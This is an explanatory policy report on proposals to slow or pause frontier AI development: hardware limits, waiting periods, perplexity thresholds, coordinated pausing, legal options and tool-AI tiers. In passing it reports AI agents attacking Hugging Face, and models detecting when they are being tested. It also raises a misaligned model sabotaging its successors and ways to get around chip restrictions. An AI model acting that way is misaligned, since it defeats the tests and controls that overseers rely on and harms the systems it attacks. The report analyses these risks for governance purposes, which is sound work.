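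Many of the inference chips that companies already sell would not be safe enough for a hardwired pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that engineers could probably repurpose some of them, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Other designs may be unsuitable because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Engineers would have to design new chips to be bad at training, and a government with enough money might still get around the restrictions.

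A developer might train a model on an inference chip without the backward calculation, by running the model many times with slightly different weights and keeping the changes that improve its answers. This is very inefficient for a large model, but it uses operations that an inference chip has to support. A chip with built-in weights would block the method, but a more flexible chip would need a reliable check on which weights it loaded. Governments could hire engineers to attack each design before mass production, because a flaw would be much harder to correct once millions of chips had been sold.

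### Caps, licences and locks

Other proposals would keep general-purpose chips but limit what owners can do with them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines several such limits with chip registries, export controls and production quotas. It would block training runs above a threshold, and they mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting point.

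They argue that every mechanism needs governance, enforcement and verification, which they compare to a tax code, the withholding of tax from wages, and a later audit. For the hardwired pause, governance would mean deciding which chips and models to allow. Most of the enforcement would come from the chip's design. Verification would still require inspecting factories and searching for old chips.

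| Technical limit | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chip | Leave out functions that training needs | Replacing existing chips takes years |
| FLOP cap | Stop the hardware after a set number of operations | Inference uses operations too, and a developer can divide a training run among many chips |
| Offline licence | Stop a chip unless its owner obtains a new digital permit | Whoever controls the permits, or steals the key to them, controls the chip |
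| Model locking | Restrict which models can run on which chips | Someone has to approve every model and update |
| Fixed set | Allow fast connections only within a set group of chips | Large groups may be useful for inference, and new methods may need less communication |
| Throttling | Slow AI work by degrees | Someone must recognise the danger in time |

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours throttling over a complete shutdown, which would often be excessive and would disrupt other work on the same system. Throttling is therefore better suited to an emergency involving one AI system than to a ten-year ban on training.

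Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. To account for better algorithms, they propose an expert panel that could lower the limit on computing power when tests showed that developers had reached the same performance with less. The hardwired pause would not need such a limit for new chips, since none of them could train a frontier model, but inspectors would need one to decide how small a hidden cluster they had to find.

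Caps and licences restrict chips that are still capable of training, so anyone who defeats the restriction gets the chip's full capability. Inference-only hardware has much less capability to unlock. Licences are easier to reverse, however, and governments could use them to let a scientific site train a model for a month without building it new chips. The two approaches could be combined, with licences on the remaining older chips and inference-only designs for new ones. Neither would affect unmodified chips that their owners had already hidden.

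## Speed limits and bans in national law and company policy

Treaties and redesigned chips take years. A national government could act sooner by limiting how its own companies develop AI, and a company can limit itself without anyone else's agreement. In the second half of 2026, employees, executives and legislators in the United States proposed several such limits, ranging from a two-week wait inside one company to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

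### The employees' request

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that led the Institute for Progress to write its five criteria. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time".

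The signatories asked the US government only to help develop the means of slowing down, a much smaller request than the immediate pause demanded in the 2023 letter. People who disagree about when or whether to slow down could therefore sign it. Some attached conditions in personal comments. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad implementation can make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

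### Why Amodei changed his mind

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

He gave two reasons for his new position. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

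Some independent evidence now supports the first concern. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

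Amodei's September plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published the second essay, which moves from voluntary steps to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

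1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
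3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

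The second principle would add the most to the baseline, because no existing law clearly lets American or European officials stop a training run or internal use. The fifth could be the strictest, but its effect depends on thresholds that Amodei leaves an agency to set. He prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no values for them.

He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He adds, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes, that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave people less protected than they are now.

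### The arithmetic of waiting

The proposal gives a number only for the waiting period, so we can estimate that part's effect. Let c be the number of days a company needs to develop a model and w the length of the wait in days. If the company cannot begin work on the next model until the wait is over, each generation takes c + w days, and the company can complete 365/(c + w) generations a year.

Even if AI reduced development time to almost nothing, a wait of w days per generation would limit the company to 365/w generations a year. That is about six with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out.

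Compared with having no wait, the number of generations falls by the fraction w/(c + w):

| Development time | Generations a year without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 (down 7%) | 1.5 (down 25%) | 1.4 (down 33%) |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 (down 13%) | 2.4 (down 40%) | 2.0 (down 50%) |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 (down 32%) | 4.1 (down 67%) | 3.0 (down 75%) |
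| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 (down 67%) | 5.4 (down 90%) | 3.8 (down 93%) |

A wait therefore holds back little progress while development is slow, and a great deal if it becomes very fast. The rule suits people who doubt that AI will soon transform its own development, since it would hardly affect them if they were right. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

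#### If development continues during the wait

These figures overstate the effect, because the rule would restrict only the use of the new model. Staff could start on its successor at once with help from older models. Suppose they work at a fraction v of the speed the new model would allow. Each generation then takes c + (1 − v)w days, if they don't finish the successor before the wait ends. With 90 days of development, a 60-day wait and work at half speed, the number of generations falls by 25% instead of 40%.

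METR's estimate gives a rough idea of v. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that help would run at about 60% of its present speed. A 60-day wait would then delay progress by 24 days, a 90-day wait by 36 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by less than six. The actual delays would probably be shorter, since older models could keep helping. But if AI took over most of the research, working without its newest model would slow a company more, and the same wait would cause a longer delay.

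Overlap also removes the cap on generations per year. Suppose development would take 30 days with the new model, and the company can work at 80% of that speed without it. It would finish the successor in 37.5 days, before a 60-day wait was over. If it could keep that up, it would complete almost ten generations a year instead of the supposed maximum of six. The wait would still ensure that every model helping with capabilities research was at least 60 days old, which gives people time to find problems in it.

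Such overlap is likely. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its November stock-market listing describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. A legislature could preserve the cap by banning all capabilities work on a successor during the wait, including work by people, but that would amount to a series of short pauses.

### Anthropic's trial and its delayed model

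Anthropic has begun applying a weaker version of the rule to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and says the period may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Meanwhile, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than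 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description for a single company, but a one-off delay postpones one model and does not limit the speed of development afterwards.

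Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog also points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, as a business risk. As the blog accepts, the disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

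The 14-day rule is harder for outsiders to check because safety research is exempt and the company decides which research counts as safety. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if they had enough access, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### A limit based on prediction

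A legal waiting period would need a definition of "much more capable". Without one, a company could improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the waiting period. Thresholds for the fifth principle have the same problem.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a large set of text that the model has not seen in training, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

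OpenAI published scores for its own models, measured on its internal code:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

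Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He worries that AI might produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research could keep up.

This has some advantages over a limit on computing power. If a better algorithm produces the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the score still reflects the improvement, whereas MIRI's treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold. The score could also give warning of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Unlike a fixed-length pause, Pachocki's limit would end only when developers had achieved something relevant to safety.

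#### What the score misses

The most serious objection to a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. Developers can later make a model much more capable without improving its score, for example by training it to reason for longer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have done little to slow the arrival of the reasoning models released between them.

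Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. A small difference in measurement could decide whether a company had to stop, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 apart on OpenAI's scale, and the model that scored 0.76 is only 0.06 away from the range in which Pachocki expects the next transformation. Regulators could reduce the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and correcting for differences in tokens, but models whose training data happened to resemble that text would still have an advantage.

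Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and would use perplexity alongside other measurements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from Microsoft's AI chief and from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score does not prove accuracy. The score looks more useful as one warning sign among several than as the sole basis for a legal limit.

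#### An evolving limit on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

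Their reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. This addresses a danger that Pachocki's milestones might not cover, since developers could solve alignment and still have reason to stop. But perplexity does not measure the gap between AI and people, so OpenAI has yet to explain how anyone would know that a model had become too intelligent.

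The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a starting date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They rely on standards agreed between companies and give governments no specific role. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

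OpenAI gives a good reason for wanting common rules. When it paused work in September, it put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. An agreement without verification would leave it with the same uncertainty.

### An earlier design: coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had worked out a more complete arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

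1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary company safety framework. A developer that finds a danger and stops alone falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard for dangers. If everyone stops, it has less to lose by testing honestly.

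Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a common auditor whose findings bind them all, or pause because the law requires it. Pachocki's proposal is closest to the agreement between developers. Amodei's second principle is closer to the legal version, but under it regulators would block a particular model without automatically stopping similar work elsewhere.

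An agreement between companies could violate antitrust law, which limits competitors' freedom to jointly hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett considered this risk a major obstacle, and it helps explain why Amodei wants government support. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid the problem.

The scheme also depends on detecting danger through tests, which has become harder since 2023. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can often detect when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects future models to get better at this. If a model behaves well only during tests, passing them is a poor reason to continue, though failing one is still a good reason to pause.

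### Four options for American law

The AI Futures Project has worked out domestic rules in more detail than either company. It calls its proposals tentative, and its numbers are examples. It suggests starting with the simplest option, then adopting the second or third, and eventually aiming for the fourth.

Under a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. According to the project, the government could impose this with little preparation. People could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile data for later training.

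One proposal would require AI companies to divide their computing power into fixed shares, with at least 70% going to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Because regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of the work and give its competitors the results. The safety share would start at only 5% and rise if the rule worked.

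Under an **older models only** rule, companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This resembles Amodei's wait but is three to four and a half times as long. The rule deliberately permits overlap, so it would set a minimum age for the models used in research but would not limit the number of generations. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and a badly aligned model would have no opportunity to sabotage its successors for nine months.

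The government would set a **maximum level of risk**, and independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe. The project's example limit is an average of 1% per company per month.

The last figure allows more risk than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. That matches the project's example, in which regulation reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. The project acknowledges that the limit is enormously high compared with limits in aviation. It chose the figure as an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

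A risk limit would reward companies for using safer designs, whereas a fixed share of computing power slows safe and dangerous work alike. A fixed share also adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, before that time is most needed. But estimates of existential risk are subjective, so companies could pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power or a model's age gives officials less room for abuse.

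### A ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and temporarily pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Sanders and Casar's pause would end when the government had adopted rules, whether or not researchers had solved any safety problem, so its value would depend on how good the rules were. Their ban would stay in force, even if safe superintelligence became possible, unless a later Congress repealed it. Unlike the ban, OpenAI's evolving limits and Amodei's thresholds both leave a route to superintelligence open.

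A ban also requires a definition that officials can apply before anyone builds the forbidden system. Current models outperform most people at some mental work but fail at tasks that people find easy. If officials waited until a model surpassed people at everything, they could be too late. A lower threshold, such as the ability to do AI research without human help, would be safer but would prohibit more systems.

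The proposals differ most in who decides when development may continue:

| Proposal | What would bring the restriction into force | Who would decide when it ends | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Training a much more capable model | The law, or an agency that extends the wait | 60 to 90 days |
| Capability thresholds in law | Crossing a threshold without matching safety improvements | An agency | None |
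| Common perplexity limits | Reaching an agreed score | Developers, under a shared standard | No first limit |
| Evolving limits on superintelligence | Reaching a threshold relative to human abilities | Developers, though OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed people | None |
| Coordinated pausing | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Developers, an auditor or the law | None |
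| Age rule for AI used in research | Completion of a model's training | The law | Nine months, as an example |
| Maximum risk | Assessors' estimates for each company | Independent assessors and the government | About 1% a month, as an example |
| Ban and temporary pause | Adoption of the bill | Congress | None |

### Too weak, or too powerful?

Some safety researchers think Amodei's plan would do too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, Common Dreams reports. The arithmetic partly supports him. Waiting periods that could not overlap would cap the number of generations in a given time, but a company could still move much faster than it does today before reaching the cap, and allowing overlap could remove it. The waiting periods also would not limit how much each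 generation improves on the last. Capability thresholds could do more, but only if they were set low enough.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody knows how to predict a model's dangers reliably. Companies might then continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection also applies to the risk limit their own organisation considers ideal. It is weaker against rules that need no judgement about a particular model, such as a pause or a minimum age for AI used in research.

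Anthropic's record also gives reason to doubt that it would support a strong version of the plan proposed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but noted that the company had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. Common Dreams describes the draft as overriding some state AI laws and letting the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that advocating his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

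Other critics think the plan would give officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would protect those companies from competition. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg similarly told AI companies to police themselves without a "cartel".

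Amodei's exemption for smaller companies would reduce the burden on most newcomers, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face rules its established rivals had helped write. The risk of official abuse is greatest where an agency has the most discretion, such as when it can block training or set and change thresholds. A fixed wait for every frontier company would be harder to misuse, though the power to extend it would need limits. Critics also object that an American law would help Chinese developers because it would not bind them.

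The two groups of critics would change the plan in opposite directions. Giving regulators more freedom to stop dangerous work would address Yoon's objection but worsen the problem Le Pogam raises. Clear numerical limits would help with both, because they would bind companies without leaving every decision to an official, but Amodei and OpenAI have so far supplied very few.

### After the midterm elections

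Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterms, gaining seats in both the House and the Senate. Some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times. A bill to limit AI development therefore has a better chance of passing Congress in 2027 than in 2026.

Trump still opposes broad restrictions and could veto such a bill. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes. They might find it easier to pass narrower measures, such as risk assessments and incident reports, than a waiting period or a ban. In return, AI companies may want the federal law to override state rules. If Congress overrode state rules in exchange for reporting duties alone, states could no longer impose the stricter limits that Amodei says they should be able to adopt.

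## Building capable tools instead of autonomous general systems

Most of the limits described so far would slow or stop frontier AI as a whole, while redirection is more selective. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people can get almost everything they want from AI without building machines that could replace them. He would "close the gates" to AI that acts on its own, works in any field and outperforms top experts, and he would encourage "tool AI" instead.

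A tool provides information or does a limited job, and a person decides what to do next, whereas an agent takes actions itself. The difference is one of degree, because people can supervise an agent closely or leave it alone for weeks.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines the danger zone by three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it do so.
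- **Generality:** it works in many fields, handles tasks its developers did not train it for, and learns new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

He thinks a system with high levels of all three could replace people entirely, and that nobody could supervise it properly. A chief executive whose AI works far faster than any human staff might see good results without understanding how the AI got them. Because rivals would be using similar systems, the executive would have little choice but to keep approving the AI's decisions.

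If one property is missing, people keep some means of control:

| Strong properties | Example | What keeps it manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Generality and intelligence | An expert system that only answers questions | People decide whether to act on the answers |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car | Its range of behaviour is predictable, so regulators know what to test |
| Autonomy and generality | A personal assistant of limited ability | People can understand and correct its work |

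Tool AI would still need careful management. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead, compares it to a chainsaw, which can kill but has no aims of its own. The chapter compares the kind of AI that would be forbidden to a pet tiger.

The plan leaves a lot of room for useful AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better than people at its task. Aguirre says it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Developers could also combine several limited systems, as long as people could follow how they worked together.

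Limiting AI to tools might also protect wages. Aguirre cites modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as machines take over parts of a job, then collapse once machines can do all of it.

For tools with some autonomy, he wants guarantees that limit what they can do. A guarantee would consist of a number, such as the probability of a given failure, and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model.

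### The limits on computing power

Aguirre does not rely on these definitions alone. He would also cap the computing power used to train and run any AI system:

| Rule | Total operations in training | Operations per second when running |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report the system | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Highest possible limit for a "small" system that escapes the strictest liability | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
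| Maximum for any system | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |

When he published the plan in March 2025, its training cap allowed more computation than had been used to train any existing model. The cap is a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies roughly 10²⁷ operations, so the largest models have probably reached the cap, and the plan would now stop developers from training anything larger.

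The cap on running speed is meant to prevent a system from thinking so fast that people cannot keep up. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips working as one system. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to handle text at human speed, so the cap would let it work 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Models that reason at length need far more. OpenAI's o3 probably needed about 10²⁰ operations per second to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles, which would put it at the cap. The cap can therefore restrict some designs much more than others, and it becomes less restrictive as models get more efficient.

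The count is stricter than usual. If a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, the large model's training also counts toward the cap, as does the work of any other AI that contributed to the result. This would make it harder to avoid the cap by splitting a job among many models. However, the count stops wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the material, and companies would have an incentive to argue that small edits were significant.

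Like MIRI's limit, both caps would weaken as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap in December 2026 would have to be about 2 × 10²⁶ to be as strict as his original 10²⁷. He accepts that governments might have to lower the caps, or that computing power might stop being a useful measure.

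Enforcement would start in the United States, where the government would order a stop to training runs above the cap. It could lift the order if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year, developers would have to register large runs. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, much like the offline licences discussed earlier. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Later, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would set up an international agency to agree on limits and monitor them.

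### Liability before regulation

New regulation takes years, so Aguirre would begin by changing who pays when AI causes harm. A victim in the United States usually has to show that a company was at fault. Developers and operators of systems with all three properties would instead face strict liability, which applies even to a company that took reasonable care. American law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

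A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. Companies could still build risky systems, but these exemptions, or safe harbours, would redirect the industry by making safer designs cost less in insurance and lawsuits.

Liability works poorly as an incentive to prevent the largest harms. No company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and the company responsible might not survive to be sued. Aguirre himself says that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he would let judges order a company to stop dangerous work.

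It is also hard to put a price on a danger before it causes harm. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers a tax on dangerous AI and says that liability has similar problems. He points out that the US government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was about $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Climate scientists can at least measure emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure of the danger hidden in an AI model.

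### Five tiers and a drug-discovery system

Regulation would eventually sort AI systems into five tiers:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One is strong | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Two are strong | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
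| 3 | All three are strong | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on major harm, plus a permanent off switch, among other conditions |
| 4 | Any model above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

Only tier 4 is banned outright, and countries could agree to lift that ban. An autonomous general system below the caps would be legal if its developer met the conditions for tier 3. Aguirre expects that companies could not meet those conditions for full human-level AI any time soon.

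Suppose a company trains a model that predicts which molecules will attach to a protein involved in a disease. The model does this better than any chemist but can do nothing else, and chemists decide which molecules to make. It is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in tier 1, and the company could train it without anyone's permission.

The company then connects the model to a robotic laboratory. For weeks at a time, the system chooses, makes and tests molecules, then uses the results to choose the next batch. It is now autonomous as well as expert, which moves it to tier 2. The company has to register it and let independent auditors try to make it misbehave. It still works only on molecules, so the company can claim the safe harbour for narrow systems.

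Suppose the company replaces the specialised model with a general one and uses it to run the whole project. The system reads the medical literature, picks the disease, writes its own software, hires outside laboratories and revises the plan when an experiment fails. It has all three properties and belongs in tier 3, even though the company is still only trying to develop a drug. Strict liability would apply, and the government would have to approve the safety plan before training began. If training took more than 10²⁷ operations, the system would be illegal.

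A system's subject area matters as well as the three properties. Aguirre would put an expert system for virology in a higher tier, even if it were narrow and passive, because of what people could do with its answers. A drug-discovery model that can recognise poisonous molecules might also belong in a higher tier.

### How easily a tool becomes an agent

The weakest boundary is between a general expert that answers questions and one that acts. In the drug example, the company might have trained its general model only to advise chemists. Engineers could turn it into an agent by adding a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and feeds back the result. The model's weights stay the same, so an inspector would have no new training run to notice.

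Aguirre largely concedes this. He notes that developers can make language models into agents by adding software around them, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He tries to deal with this by defining a system as autonomous if a modest modification would make it so. But a regulator who applied that test strictly might put nearly every capable general model in tier 3. Few systems might then legally qualify as an "expert that only answers questions", one of the most valuable tools the plan is supposed to allow.

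Making a model more reliable can also make it more autonomous, even if the developer only set out to reduce mistakes. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 54% of the time, so someone has to watch it. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the same task 98% of the time and a 100-step task about 90% of the time, and users can leave it to work alone.

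Events since 2023 support the same conclusion. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. He says this was partly by design, but mostly because models of that generation were not competent enough for people to trust them with complex actions. By February 2025, OpenAI was selling Deep Research, which does multi-step research on the internet, and 17 months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

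Narrow systems are much safer. Nobody can turn AlphaFold into a general agent by running it in a loop, because it works only on proteins. A general agent could still use it as a tool, but the danger would then come from the agent. The plan can therefore separate narrow AI from agents fairly reliably, but keeping passive general AI from becoming an agent depends on controlling what people build around the model.

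### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants to build a general system that is passive by design. He and his colleagues described it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

Today's chatbots learn to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio worries that they pick up human-like goals, including self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead try to explain what it observes. One part would produce theories about the world and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. If Scientist AI read a false claim on the internet, it should learn that someone made the claim and try to explain why they made it, without treating the claim as true or repeating it to satisfy a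 user.

Bengio suggests three uses for Scientist AI. It could help human researchers form hypotheses and plan experiments, and help them work out whether and how to build more powerful AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

This last use requires very strict standards. Suppose the guard allows any action with no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. An agent that took a million independent actions, each at that limit, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The guard would also have to recognise dangerous plans in which each step looks harmless.

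Scientist AI would supply the general expert without goals that Aguirre's plan needs, but it wouldn't stop companies from building agents while Bengio's team worked on it. Someone could also put the finished system in a loop and ask it which action would best achieve a goal. The combination would be an agent even if the AI itself had no goals. Bengio's design could reduce the danger that an AI develops harmful goals by itself, but not the danger that people give it harmful goals.

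### The demand for autonomy

A limit on building agents is also hard to maintain if customers want them. A company that buys a tool still has to pay someone to use it, while an agent might do the whole job. Aguirre describes the prize as a large share of the world's $100 trillion in yearly economic output. He also expects people to give up control gradually because each step makes life easier. A person who has approved an assistant's good suggestions hundreds of times will eventually stop reading them.

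AI companies are among the keenest users of autonomous systems. METR estimates that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speedup, which suggests that a developer might lose a lot by going back to tools that need constant direction. A redirection law would therefore require these companies to give up both a product and a way of making better products.

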